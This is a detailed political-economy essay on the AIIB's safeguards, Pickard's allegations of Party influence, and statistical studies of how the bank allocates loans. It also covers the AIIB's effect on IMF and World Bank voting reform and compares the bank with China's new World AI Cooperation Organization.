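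But investors in AAA bonds care mainly about being repaid, so the rating gives the bank a strong reason to avoid bad loans and a weaker one to consult villagers about a road. Scandals can damage a lender's reputation, and a project may fail if local people oppose it, but neither risk gives the bank a reason to adopt the older banks' entire approach to resettlement.

The convenience of using partners' project checks explains the AIIB's early practice better than it explains the bank's own rules. In 2016 the AIIB had few staff and wanted to start lending quickly, and the World Bank and the ADB had projects ready. Using their checks was also inexpensive. Even in the first half of 2026, the AIIB paid less than $2 million in co-financing service fees, compared with $92 million for its own staff. But a bank that only wanted access to those projects could have accepted its partners' rules case by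 case, without adopting similar rules for the projects it financed alone.

The conditions rich members set for joining were probably the main reason the bank made written commitments on safeguards. These members had said publicly that they were joining to secure high standards, and their parliaments would have to ratify the charter. China also needed them for the bank's credit rating.

The New Development Bank's five founders also wanted a good credit rating and could hire experienced staff, but they had no Western governments to satisfy. They gave borrowers' own environmental systems a larger role than the AIIB does. The comparison is imperfect, because the founders were also the bank's first borrowers and may have trusted their own regulators for good reasons. Still, it suggests that selling bonds is not enough to make a new lender adopt the World Bank's safeguards.

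Adopting existing standards did not guarantee that the bank would keep them. *The AIIB as an ordinary development bank* argues that China kept room to reform the bank in the longer term. Changing a major policy, which presumably includes the safeguards, takes three-quarters of the votes, so China could not do it with its veto alone. The bank's European members, excluding Russia and Belarus, have about 22% of the votes. Together with Australia and South Korea they have about 29%, enough to stop China from weakening the safeguards if they all vote against it.

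## The case that the bank extends Chinese influence while keeping the rules

A development bank can keep all its rules and still serve its largest shareholder. *Not Two Worlds* (Huikuri and Shim, 2026) cites several studies which found that countries friendly with the United States had easier access to loans from the IMF, the World Bank and the ADB, although the World Bank and the ADB bar political lending. People who distrust the AIIB can therefore ask who runs it from day to day, which countries get its loans and what China gains, without disputing the rules or showing that China has broken the bank's charter.

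The bank's structure gives sceptics grounds for doubt, because its directors live abroad and its president can approve some loans without them. Both presidents so far are former Chinese vice-ministers of finance. The second, Zou Jiayi, has also held senior posts in the Communist Party's anti-corruption arm and its political advisory body, according to Zhu's *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System* (2026). Under the charter, the president and staff owe their duty entirely to the bank, but sceptics doubt that a party member working in Beijing can always put that duty first.

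### Pickard's allegations

Bob Pickard, a Canadian public relations executive who ran the bank's communications department for fifteen months, is the best-known insider to make this case. He resigned on 12 June 2023, left China, and alleged on social media that "party people run the bank", according to Razdan's *Canada halts 'government-led activity' at AIIB*. That December he gave a fuller account to the Canadian parliament's Special Committee on the Canada–People's Republic of China Relationship, which published it in *Evidence* (2023).

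Most of what Pickard described happened in or around the president's office. He said that two party officials there controlled what reached Jin Liqun, then the president, and that the office had installed security locks, so even the vice-presidents had to be buzzed in. By his account, his own assistant, a party member, was secretly reporting to the most senior party member in the office. The office also wrote messages for the Chinese media that differed from what the bank was telling foreigners in English. Pickard said he had stopped the bank from publishing photographs of Jin meeting world leaders under the Chinese flag.

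None of these claims concerns a loan. When a committee member asked for projects or decisions that clearly served China's interests, Pickard named no project. He suggested comparing the bank's borrowers with the members of the Belt and Road and the recipients of China's own loans, and said a pattern would emerge. He also had no documents, and said that taking any would have landed him in a Chinese jail or in court. That is a reasonable excuse, but his account still rests largely on his word.

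Three of his staff had also complained about him, and the bank's ombudsman was looking into the complaints. A hostile reader could conclude that he blamed the party for an ordinary office dispute. But he says he first tried to resign in May over the party's influence and that Jin talked him out of it.

### What the bank's review could find out

The bank called the allegations "baseless" on 15 June, in the same statement that announced a review of them. It also said that "no one state or political party has any say" over its direction, according to Q107, a Canadian radio station. That is an overstatement, because China can block a capital increase or the election of a president.

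The AIIB published the review on 7 July (AIIB 2023). The general counsel led it, a group of directors oversaw it, and the team interviewed more than 30 people, including the president and all the senior managers. The team found "no evidence of undue or improper influence" in the bank's decisions, but it also found that the bank had been slow to deal with staff complaints. It recommended telling staff more about how managers and directors reach decisions. Gu Bin, a Chinese legal scholar, called the report authoritative and the affair a storm in a teacup.

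Pickard called the report "a despicable pack of lies". He had refused an interview because the bank would not give him access to his old files, and the team never received the written statement he had promised. According to the report itself, the team had only twelve days and could not verify his allegations.

The larger problem is that the team relied on the absence of complaints about political influence in board minutes and the staff grievance system. Pickard was describing an informal network, which would leave no trace in minutes, and an employee who feared party members would be unlikely to report them to a manager. The minutes are better evidence about policy. The directors discussed the 2022 energy strategy four times before approving it, and officials from dozens of governments would probably have noticed if China had dictated it. Influence over appointments, travel and publicity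 would be much easier to hide, and Pickard's account is most detailed on these. One part of his account also fits the public record, since Jin had described the bank's purpose differently to audiences in Washington and in China.

### Canada's long review

Chrystia Freeland, then Canada's finance minister, halted all government activity at the bank on the day Pickard made his allegations public. Six months later she extended the review to the bank's investments, safeguards and handling of complaints, and said that Canada's participation would "remain indefinitely suspended", according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Canada consulting with international partners* (2023). By then Canadian officials had discussed the bank with Australia, Germany, Sweden and Britain, none of which followed Canada's example. In a 2025 article republished by Asia Times, Tamar Gutner, the political scientist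 who considers the bank largely similar to its peers, wrote that no other member had expressed such concern.

Canada is still a member of the bank and holds shares for which it has paid US$159.2 million. Steven Kuhn, a finance ministry official, told the parliamentary committee that his department had held more than 40 interviews and found "some weaknesses" in the bank's governance, but he didn't describe them. The department has refused to release its findings, and it blacked out key details of a 2025 memo to the current finance minister, according to the Western Standard.

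China Money Network's *Canada Stalls on Rejoining China-Led Bank Amid Diplomatic Tensions* (2026) reported that the review was still open in October 2026. In the article, Guy Saint-Jacques, a former Canadian ambassador to China, said that the bank was soundly managed and that the real question was whether Canadian companies gained enough from it. Kuhn knew of four contracts on the bank's projects that involved Canadian companies. Jeff Mahon, a former foreign ministry official, thought that China would see Canada's return as a win and that Canada should get something in exchange.

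Mahon expected a decision when the prime minister, Mark Carney, met Xi Jinping, which he did in Shenzhen on 17 November. Carney's news release, reprinted in Meanwhile… back up North's *Carney meets Zi Jinping* (2026), lists tariff relief, a trade mission and scholarships but doesn't mention a return to the bank. Global Affairs Canada's *Why does Canada invest in multilateral development banks?* (2026), from late October, also omits the AIIB from its list of Canada's partner development banks.

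After nearly three and a half years, Canada, the only government that has formally investigated Pickard's allegations, has neither confirmed nor rejected them in public. If it now returns to the bank as part of a wider deal with China, that will be weak evidence of whether Pickard was right.

### No refusals and no registered complaints

According to Huikuri and Shim, the bank's directors have never turned down a project, and all their approvals have been unanimous. This sounds worse than it is, because staff drop weak projects before the board sees them, as they do at the World Bank. The AIIB's 2023 review likewise describes an initial screening, a concept review, due diligence and an appraisal before approval.

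Some planned projects do get dropped. The AIIB had planned to lend $200 million for Amaravati, a new state capital in India, alongside $300 million from the World Bank. India withdrew its request to the World Bank, and the AIIB then pulled out.

But if the important choices come before the board meets, any political interference would too. Huikuri and Shim think it would be most likely in the first two stages, when staff decide which ideas to pursue and examine the borrower's documents. The president's office is present at these stages without the directors, so someone who believes Pickard would take little reassurance from a unanimous board vote.

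The bank's complaints mechanism should provide another check, but Zhu wrote in March 2026 that it had never registered a complaint, and campaigners see this as evidence that it doesn't work. On projects that another development bank leads, villagers would probably complain to that bank, which would partly explain the lack of complaints. But the AIIB has financed about 230 projects without another development bank, including roads, power lines and other types of works that often displace people or damage land.

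It is hard to believe that none of the bank's projects has harmed anyone. Those affected may not know that they can complain, or the bank may have judged their complaints ineligible. The bank's 2023 review describes the complaints unit as part of an oversight system built on the experience of its peers, which explains the system's design but doesn't address the criticism of its results. The empty register isn't itself evidence of Chinese influence, but it means that one of the few independent sources of information about the bank's conduct has produced nothing.

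### Which countries get the projects

Huikuri and Shim tested for Chinese influence without relying on insiders. They collected data on 354 AIIB projects to see which countries got them. If China uses the bank to reward its friends, countries that vote with China at the United Nations, trade heavily with it or belong to the Belt and Road Initiative should get more projects.

Their sample covers 62 member countries, without China or the high-income members, and has one observation for each country in each year of membership, 508 in all. For each observation they recorded whether the country got at least one AIIB project that year. They then compared this with how much the World Bank had committed to the country the year before, with its ties to China and the United States, and with its income, growth and level of democracy. The estimates from their fullest model include these:

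| Characteristic of the country | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank finance in the previous year (log) | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| Votes differently from China at the UN | 0.155 | 0.233 |
| Trade with China, relative to GDP (log) | −0.203 | 1.087 |
| Member of the Belt and Road | 0.324 | 0.237 |
| Founding member of the AIIB | 1.006 | 0.244 |

As a rule of thumb, an estimate has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The estimates for World Bank finance and founding membership easily meet that threshold, but none of those for ties with China does. The AIIB tended to lend where the World Bank had already lent, but AIIB projects did not predict later World Bank loans.

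This is evidence against the simplest version of the sceptics' case, and against the pattern that Pickard told the committee to look for. It doesn't rule the pattern out, because the Belt and Road estimate is positive and its margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 0.8, which would be a strong preference. The founders' advantage could be a reward for being the first to support China's project, as a sceptic might say, or it could reflect where they are, since most of the developing countries among them are in Asia, where the bank is meant to lend. The model has no separate control for region.

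The two banks' lending could be correlated simply because some countries borrow a lot from every lender. To get closer to cause and effect, Huikuri and Shim used an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts World Bank lending but should have no other connection with AIIB projects. Their variable combines how much a country has usually borrowed from the World Bank since 2000 with how much ready cash the World Bank has in a given year. When cash is short, the World Bank tends to favour its regular clients, so the World Bank's finances make their loans hold up better than other countries' loans. If the regular clients also do better at the AIIB after such years, World Bank lending is probably the cause.

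They do, and the estimated effect is 0.105 for each unit on the logarithmic scale. In other words:

change in probability = 0.105 × ln(new World Bank finance / old World Bank finance)

If the World Bank doubles its lending to a country from $500 million to $1 billion, the country's chance of getting an AIIB project the next year rises by about seven percentage points.

### Whether the bank is poaching clients

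Huikuri and Shim conclude that China is using the bank to "poach" the World Bank's most important clients. They argue that China gains more by winning over countries close to the United States than by rewarding existing supporters. India, which has an uneasy relationship with China, has received more AIIB money than any other country, and Turkey, a US ally, comes third.

Their best evidence is that countries were more likely to get AIIB projects while they held a seat on the World Bank's board, even after allowing for how much the World Bank was lending them. Most developing countries share a director with others, and the job rotates within each group. A country's need for roads doesn't rise when one of its officials becomes a director, so demand for loans doesn't easily explain the result, but it makes sense if China wants friends on the board.

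However, a seat might also make a government better at borrowing, since its officials spend two years watching how a lender judges proposals. India is also the only country whose lasting characteristics the models adjust for. If governments with capable finance ministries hold seats more often and also prepare better projects, some of the apparent effect of a seat would come from the ministries' ability.

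Huikuri and Shim acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption behind the instrumental variable, which is that a shortage of cash at the World Bank does not affect its regular clients' chances at the AIIB in any other way. A global crisis could break this assumption by draining the World Bank's cash while its regular clients were asking every lender for help.

Their tests also don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the two banks often finance the same projects. If the World Bank approves a loan one year and the AIIB joins the project the next, the AIIB is following the World Bank, but as a partner. None of the tests leaves out these joint projects. The instrumental variable doesn't solve the problem, because a larger World Bank programme would also cause more joint lending.

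Joint lending could also account for some of their supporting evidence. They found that the AIIB is more likely to assign the World Bank's larger clients project leaders who have worked at Western-led international organisations, most often the World Bank. They read this as an attempt to impress those clients. But former World Bank staff are also the obvious people to lead a project when the two banks lend jointly.

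Two further tests are weaker than they look. World Bank lending predicted AIIB loans to governments but not to companies, which fits the idea that China wants influence over governments. But the margins of error on the two estimates, 0.054 and 0.027, are too wide to be confident that they differ. Huikuri and Shim also reason that, because the AIIB finances infrastructure, it should follow only the World Bank's infrastructure loans if it were just copying the World Bank's judgement about good projects. It followed the other loans too. But Kuhn told the Canadian committee that about a third of the AIIB's lending up to then, $11.1 billion, had gone to relieving the economic and health effects of Covid. The World Bank's non-infrastructure lending would have been a useful guide for those loans.

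The link between the two banks' lending therefore looks solid, but the motive is much less certain. Huikuri and Shim call their evidence on motive "suggestive", which seems right. They also don't measure whether China got anything in return for the loans, such as a vote at the World Bank or silence on a subject that matters to Beijing.

### An earlier finding that points the other way

Kaya, Kilby and Kay reached a different result in a 2021 paper on whether the bank is an instrument of Chinese influence. They studied the bank's first three years and found that countries without close economic ties to China were more likely to get the bank's loans. They called this "remedial multilateralism", meaning that China uses a multilateral bank to make up for relationships that are weak elsewhere. They called the alternative, in which the bank adds to already strong relationships, "supplementary".

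Huikuri and Shim looked for the same pattern in a much larger sample and did not find it after controlling for a country's ties with the World Bank and the United States. The early result may have reflected the World Bank's lending. In its first years the AIIB lent mostly alongside other development banks, so it largely shared their borrowers, and some of those countries may have had little trade with China. The early result also covered only three years of lending, so a few large projects could have affected it. Or the bank may have changed as it grew.

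The newer result has some exceptions too. In some of Huikuri and Shim's additional checks, countries that voted differently from China received somewhat more money, and countries that traded more with China were somewhat more likely to get a project. Both results are weak, and only the second would suggest that the bank favors countries with closer ties to China.

Neither paper found that the bank favours China's existing friends. Where they disagree is over whom China might be courting.

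### The showcase

The AIIB follows the norms of development banking, but China's other lenders often don't, and China is pursuing both approaches at once. Gutner warns that this could turn the bank into a "Potemkin village", after the fake settlements that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The comparison is a little unfair, since the AIIB's wind farms and railways are real. The danger is that foreigners will judge all Chinese lending by the AIIB, which was designed for them to see.

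That part is small next to the overseas lending of China's two big state banks. Some Belt and Road loans have raised concerns about corruption, cost and secrecy.

The line between the AIIB and the Belt and Road has also become less clear. For years the bank's managers insisted the two were separate, and Pickard said Jin had personally asked him to convey this. More recently, the managers have talked of "synergy" with Belt and Road lenders. The bank also hosts the secretariat of the Multilateral Cooperation Center for Development Finance, a fund that gives grants and other support for infrastructure in countries where those lenders work. Writing in Asia Times, Gutner accepts that this may blur the distinction but sees no sign that it has weakened the bank's standards.

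The showcase argument is hard to test because it needs evidence that the AIIB's reputation has made governments less careful about other Chinese loans. Gutner warns that this could happen, not that it already has. The AIIB could also have the opposite effect if officials who learn to assess projects such as dams there apply the same care when they move to a ministry or a state lender.

### Influence that depends on good conduct

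The bank can adopt existing standards and still extend Chinese influence. Evidence that it follows those standards counts only against the kinds of influence that require breaking them. For example, if Beijing wanted a road, the president's office might push through a loan for it that had failed its environmental review.

Most of the benefits to China that the sceptics describe depend on the bank behaving properly, and China would lose them if the bank stopped. The bank appeals to wary neighbours and to investors because it isn't simply China's. Pickard says it shows off its rich members to attract Western capital and keep Washington friendly. India would hardly have become the bank's largest borrower if it saw the bank as an arm of the Chinese state. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, evidently saw no contradiction between the bank's standards and closer links with the Belt and Road. According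 to Zhu, he called for those links in the same speech at the bank's 2025 annual meeting in which he praised it as "rule-based" and "high-standard".

The United States has long benefited from the World Bank in a similar way. If Huikuri and Shim are right, the AIIB now resembles the older banks in its politics as well as its safeguards, but China is using it to win new friends rather than mainly to reward existing ones, as the United States did.

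This kind of influence gives China a reason to keep the rules only as long as it values the bank's reputation more than what it could gain by breaking them. The bank's decision to put business with Russia and Belarus on hold in 2022 was only a mild test, because loans to Russia mattered far more to Russia than to China. A dispute over Taiwan or the South China Sea would be a harder test, because China would have to weigh the bank's reputation against its own interests.

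## Whether the new bank changed the IMF and World Bank

If China founded the AIIB partly to stimulate reform, as Wang argued, we would expect the IMF and World Bank to have given China more say once the new bank became a serious competitor. Congress approved the stalled IMF reform in December 2015, a week before the AIIB's charter came into force, which at first seems to fit that expectation.

### Whether the bank moved Congress

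The reform passed nine months after American allies rushed to join the Chinese bank, which had strengthened the US Treasury's argument for it. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew could now point to a bank that Britain was joining, instead of warning that emerging economies might go elsewhere.

But the AIIB cannot have affected what China received, because IMF members had settled the terms in 2010. At most it sped up an increase in votes that the other members had already granted. The timing also has a simpler explanation. Many opponents had objected to IMF bailouts, and the final law partly addressed their objections. In *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, a backgrounder from a group that supports the two institutions, Ranck and Smith attribute the delay to a five-year struggle between the administration and Congress over the package and related reforms. They don't mention the AIIB, though their account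 is too short for the omission to mean much.

The vote is weak evidence that the AIIB mattered, since the reform was one item in a large spending bill that many members of Congress probably supported for other reasons. Stronger evidence would be a legislator who had opposed the reform in 2014 and then changed sides, giving the Chinese bank as the reason. Congress had also approved the World Bank's voting reform in 2012, before Xi Jinping had proposed any rival. The AIIB may have helped Lew's case a little, but there is no good evidence that it decided the outcome.

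### Fewer World Bank projects for the founders

The evidence about the World Bank's borrowers is better. In *Strategic Evaluations* (2025), Qian, Vreeland and Zhao write that the AIIB's founders appear to have turned away from some World Bank projects. They had earlier estimated how many, using data on 155 countries, including 31 AIIB founders, that borrowed from the World Bank between 1992 and 2019. They counted the new infrastructure projects that the World Bank approved for each country each year, defining infrastructure broadly to include agriculture and telecommunications.

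The obvious method is to compare the change among founders after 2016 with the change among everyone else. That works only if the two groups had been following similar trends before, and they had not. So the researchers used a statistical model that learns each country's pattern from the earlier years and predicts how many projects the founders would have had if the AIIB had never opened. Then:

effect = actual projects − predicted projects

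On average, each founder got 0.66 fewer new World Bank infrastructure projects a year, a fall of about 22% from the three it could have expected. If that held for all 31 founders, the World Bank approved about twenty fewer infrastructure projects a year. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the AIIB had opened in 2014, and found no effect until the real opening date.

The drop was largest in 2017 and smaller in 2018. By 2019 the researchers could not distinguish it from zero, and the pandemic made later years hard to compare. The amount the founders borrowed for infrastructure also seems to have fallen, but that estimate is much less certain. Some governments may have borrowed similar amounts through fewer, larger projects.

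The evidence points more towards the founders' own choice as the cause of the drop than towards Huikuri and Shim's explanation, that the World Bank was punishing countries for joining a rival. The founders' other World Bank projects did not fall, and a bank that wanted to punish them would have had little reason to spare schools and hospitals. The conditions on their loans did not get tougher either, and there is weak evidence that they got slightly lighter.

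It is less clear why the founders would turn away. The AIIB was quicker, taking about seven months on average from concept to approval. The World Bank took more than two years from concept to first payment, but the real difference is smaller because first payment comes after approval. The founders were not just replacing World Bank loans with AIIB loans, since the drop also appeared among founders that had not yet borrowed from the AIIB, and it remained when the researchers added AIIB projects to the World Bank's total. They may have been waiting for the AIIB, or trying to show the World Bank that they had a choice. China was also lending heavily to many of these countries through the Belt and Road, which may account for some of the drop.

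A World Bank specialist posted to one of the AIIB's founding countries told the researchers that the World Bank had tried to win projects back. *Strategic Evaluations* looks for a less visible form of this effort in the ratings that the World Bank gives finished projects. Openly rewarding members for going elsewhere would encourage others to do the same, but Qian and colleagues reason that a generous rating could please a founder without other borrowers noticing. Even if the World Bank did rate founders' projects generously, the ratings would not give those governments more votes.

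### Whether the World Bank returned to infrastructure

If the World Bank returned to funding roads and power stations, China would get something it had long wanted from the Bank, even without extra votes. *Emulate or differentiate* (Zeitz, 2021) tested whether Chinese competition led to such a return, using data on World Bank and Chinese finance in more than 100 countries. The World Bank could either copy China or specialise in things China did not offer, such as help with governance and social services. Zeitz found that it copied China. Infrastructure made up a larger share of its projects in countries that received more Chinese money, and data from regions within countries showed the same pattern.

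That result is now weaker. According to the journal's correction, Zeitz miscalculated the infrastructure share, and with the error fixed, the main result holds only under a narrower definition of infrastructure projects. Because the study measured competition from China's own lending, it also cannot show what the AIIB did, though a World Bank manager who worried about Chinese loans would probably worry about the AIIB as well.

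Overall, however, infrastructure fell from around 40% of lending by the World Bank's main arm to about 20% in 2022, according to the Center for Global Development. In dollars, it fell from $15 billion in 2010 to about $6 billion. Zeitz could still be right, because the World Bank might have cut infrastructure less in countries where it faced Chinese competition. But China had wanted the World Bank as a whole to lend more for infrastructure, and six years after the AIIB opened it was lending far less.

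Research on Africa found even less change. *China in Africa* (Humphrey and Michaelowa, 2018) examined whether the World Bank or the African Development Bank had changed how much it lent, or for what, as Chinese finance grew. It combined statistical tests with interviews of officials in three borrowing countries. Total lending to each country and aid from individual rich governments changed little in response. The two banks' cheap loans to poorer countries went to much the same sectors as before. Lending did shift in countries too well off for cheap loans, but they were a small minority of those receiving Chinese finance.

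Other scholars cite this as evidence that traditional lenders kept their bargaining power. This inference is reasonable, but Humphrey and Michaelowa measured the amounts and sectors of loans, which would not show whether a government had won easier conditions on a loan of the same size. Swedlund (2017) studied bargaining power more directly, with a survey and country case studies. According to Huikuri and Shim, the study found that traditional aid was still important to African governments, which limits how far they can threaten to do without it.

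The findings on Africa and on the AIIB's founders may both be right. Humphrey and Michaelowa studied Chinese government money in a region where many countries depend on cheap loans, whereas the founders were mostly in Asia and often had other ways to borrow. The founders had also just defied the United States by joining the AIIB. A rival lender probably helps most when a borrower is able to refuse the old lender's loans.

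### Votes at the IMF since 2016

China's share of IMF quotas has not moved since the 2010 package took effect.

| General Review of Quotas | Outcome | Change in China's quota share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14th (2010) | Quotas double | From 4.0% to 6.4% | In force since January 2016 |
| 15th (2020) | No increase | None | Closed |
| 16th (2023) | Quotas rise by 50% | None | Not in force |
| 17th (due by December 2028) | Guiding principles so far | Undecided | Under discussion |

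Under the sixteenth review, China's quota would rise from about SDR 30.5 billion to SDR 46 billion, but every other quota would rise by the same proportion, so China's share would stay at 6.4%. When members agreed to this in December 2023, the AIIB had been open for almost eight years. If the AIIB gave China bargaining power at the IMF, it was not enough to raise China's share in this review.

Even this increase has not taken effect. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, short of the 85% required, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain had consented, but the United States had not, and the other members cannot reach the threshold without its 17.43%. Members also have to cut the standby credit line that the new quotas would partly replace, which requires consent from lenders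 providing 90% of the money. By the same date, lenders providing 83.90% had consented.

The board moved the deadline for consent from November 2025 to 15 May 2026, then extended it again. The IMF's ministerial committee was still urging governments to finish when it met in Bangkok on 16 and 17 October 2026, according to Eastmoney's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议* (2026).

Unlike the 2010 package, this one would leave the American share of quotas unchanged. The Trump administration asked Congress to approve it in its fiscal year 2026 budget, and three days before the Bangkok meeting ended, Scott Bessent said he was still working to get approval (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026)). One obstacle is an accounting dispute. Ranck and Smith explain that the Congressional Budget Office disagrees with the Treasury and the White House about how much a quota increase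 costs, and the answer affects how much Congress can spend on other things. They note that Congress got past the same disagreement in 2015 and 2020. The dispute has little to do with China, so a Chinese-led bank gives legislators no obvious reason to settle it faster.

### The Diriyah principles

Any change in China's share now depends on the seventeenth review. In autumn 2024 the IMF's ministerial committee promised to develop, by June 2025, "possible approaches" to redistributing quotas. *IMFC Chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025), from the Bretton Woods Project, a frequent critic of the IMF and World Bank, reports that the committee later postponed this to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles for discussion. In April 2026 the committee endorsed eight such principles, named after Diriyah, a town near Riyadh.

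The fifth principle matters most to China. Quota shares should "better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy", and changes should protect the poorest members. But each review should avoid "excessive change" in any member's share, and under the fourth principle, reform should be gradual and widely acceptable. Members have agreed to develop a new quota formula, but the principles the IMF published contain no formula or timetable.

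The limit on change could considerably slow the rise in China's quota share. The 2010 package raised that share by 2.4 percentage points. Two more increases of that size would bring it to 11.2%, still below the roughly 15% of world output that China had in 2016. With reviews five years apart, that would take about a decade, even if Congress approved each increase promptly.

Other principles keep the 2025 executive board as the starting point for any change in its size or make-up, and call for an open and merit-based choice of managing director, a post that has always gone to a European. Under the eighth, all members should carry out agreed reforms "in a timely manner". The United States apparently prompted that principle, but it gives the Fund no way to make Congress act.

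The governor of Saudi Arabia's central bank, Ayman Al-Sayari, called the principles a "historic milestone" after nearly two decades of impasse (Al-Sayari, in *Statement*). That seems generous, since the principles do not reallocate any votes, although governments that disagree about the quota formula did agree on them. In Bangkok, the governor of China's central bank, Pan Gongsheng, asked for a new formula soon, a clear timetable and a meaningful change in quota shares.

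Bessent also accepted that any redistribution should reflect members' positions in the world economy. But he said the Fund already had enough resources, and that future reviews should depend on whether it needs more. The IMF usually shifts shares by giving some members a larger part of an overall increase, so a government that sees no need for more money can delay redistribution without opposing it. Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026) adds that the seventeenth review cannot finish until Congress approves the money for the sixteenth. China also had to wait for Congress after 2010.

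### World Bank votes and the end of lending to China

The World Bank is a fairer test than the IMF because the AIIB competes with it directly. Lipscy's theory also predicts that the World Bank should adapt sooner. In 2018, after the AIIB opened, shareholders agreed to increase the World Bank's capital, which raised China's share of the votes from about 4.5% to nearly 6%. Competition from Beijing may have made shareholders more willing to put in money. But the United States also got terms it wanted. Richer borrowers such as China would pay more for their loans, and the Bank would lend a larger share of its money to poorer countries.

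The next attempt, a review of shareholdings, effectively ended in April 2026 without any realignment. According to a World Bank document quoted by Devex, there was "not sufficient support for issuing new shares". The next review is due in 2030. That September, the BRICS finance ministers and central bank governors were still asking for a stronger voice in both institutions, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026).

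The World Bank plans to stop lending to China. Its members expect countries to "graduate", or stop borrowing from its main arm, once they are rich enough and can raise money elsewhere. Bessent wants the Bank to phase out loans to all governments that have long met the criteria, and its loans to Poland are also due to end. China's graduation would probably have come up even without the AIIB, because it is hard to justify loans meant to reduce poverty for a country that finances other countries' railways.

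The AIIB may have made the change easier for China to accept. Huikuri and Shim point out that China itself borrows a lot from the AIIB. But China could manage without either bank's money.

China may also lose informal influence when World Bank lending to it ends. Kersting and Kilby (2020), in *Hidden Dragon*, suggest that China kept borrowing partly because being a large client gave it such influence. The World Bank needs a steady supply of new projects and wants borrowers to repay old loans on time, so it is likely to listen when a large borrower threatens to cancel projects. China made such a threat in the mid-2000s over anti-corruption investigations. Once the lending ends, it can no longer make these threats, and its share of the votes will not rise to compensate.

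### What the bank can plausibly claim

The best case that the AIIB changed either institution is that it gave some developing countries another place to go for infrastructure loans. For two or three years they took fewer projects to the World Bank, which apparently tried to win them back. The AIIB may also have helped China gain votes at the World Bank in 2018, but its influence there is much harder to separate from what the United States wanted. There is little sign that it helped China at the IMF, where China's only gain since 2010 was one that members had agreed to before the AIIB existed.

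As Morse and Keohane would expect, competition from the AIIB has achieved less where someone can veto reform. When Kazakhstan or Bangladesh takes a road project to the AIIB, the World Bank's staff lose a client and have a reason to offer better service. But members of the US Congress lose almost nothing, and China cannot get more votes at the IMF without their approval.

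## China's World AI Cooperation Organization compared with the bank

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) just over ten years after governments signed the AIIB's charter. WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, is the closest current parallel to the bank. China again wanted to host the headquarters, complained that existing arrangements gave some countries too little say, and offered wide membership. But WAICO has so far published no budget and attracted hardly any rich countries. China became the first state to ratify the WAICO treaty in early November 2026.

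### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang announced the plan for the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

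A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. Eight more countries signed at the end of that month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives the dates.

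The standing committee of China's parliament ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and that 38 states had become founding members (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). China therefore counts the later signatories as founders too. At the AIIB, the last applicants had hurried to meet a deadline for becoming founders.

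### What the treaty provides

Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, reviews the treaty article by article. The treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI. The organisation's functions include training, matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out.

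The Council needs two-thirds of the members present and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. If M is the number of members and everyone present votes, then, rounding up each time:

quorum = 2/3 × M

votes needed at the smallest valid meeting = 2/3 × quorum

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at that meeting |
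|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras puts the number for 29 members at 13, but it should be 14. He also warns that one vote could carry a decision once the treaty takes effect, which requires only three ratifications. That could happen only if two members attended the meeting and one abstained. But he is right that a three-member WAICO would hardly be a world organisation.

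In effect, each member has one vote. China would have one of 38 votes, or 2.6%, and no veto, compared with 26.4% of the votes at the AIIB. If all 38 members voted, China would need twelve others to block a decision. China has far less formal power in WAICO than in the bank, though it provides the headquarters and much of the technology that members are likely to use.

Members will pay annual dues, which the Council will set using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Council may also take a country's level of development into account. WAICO can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. It can also earn revenue from joint projects.

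Any state can apply to join. The treaty sets no criteria for membership, but the Council must approve each application. The word "state" probably rules out Taiwan, which could at least apply to the AIIB as a member of the ADB. A member can leave with a year's notice.

The treaty leaves the scale of dues and the Council's rules of procedure to later decisions, and China has not said how large the budget will be or what it will contribute. WAICO was still settling its leadership after the first 37 states had signed, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China.

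### Who is outside which AI bodies

Several AI groups admit countries on the basis of shared values. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was launched in 2020 by mostly advanced economies, and its stated basis is human rights and its members' democratic values. The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes human rights, democracy and the rule of law in its full title. A government that rejects those commitments is unlikely to be welcome in such groups, and may not want to join.

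Other bodies are regional, such as the African Union, which has its own AI strategy. At the United Nations, every state can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. A country outside the Western groups therefore still has other forums, though Magliveras points out that the UN's initiatives cannot produce binding rules.

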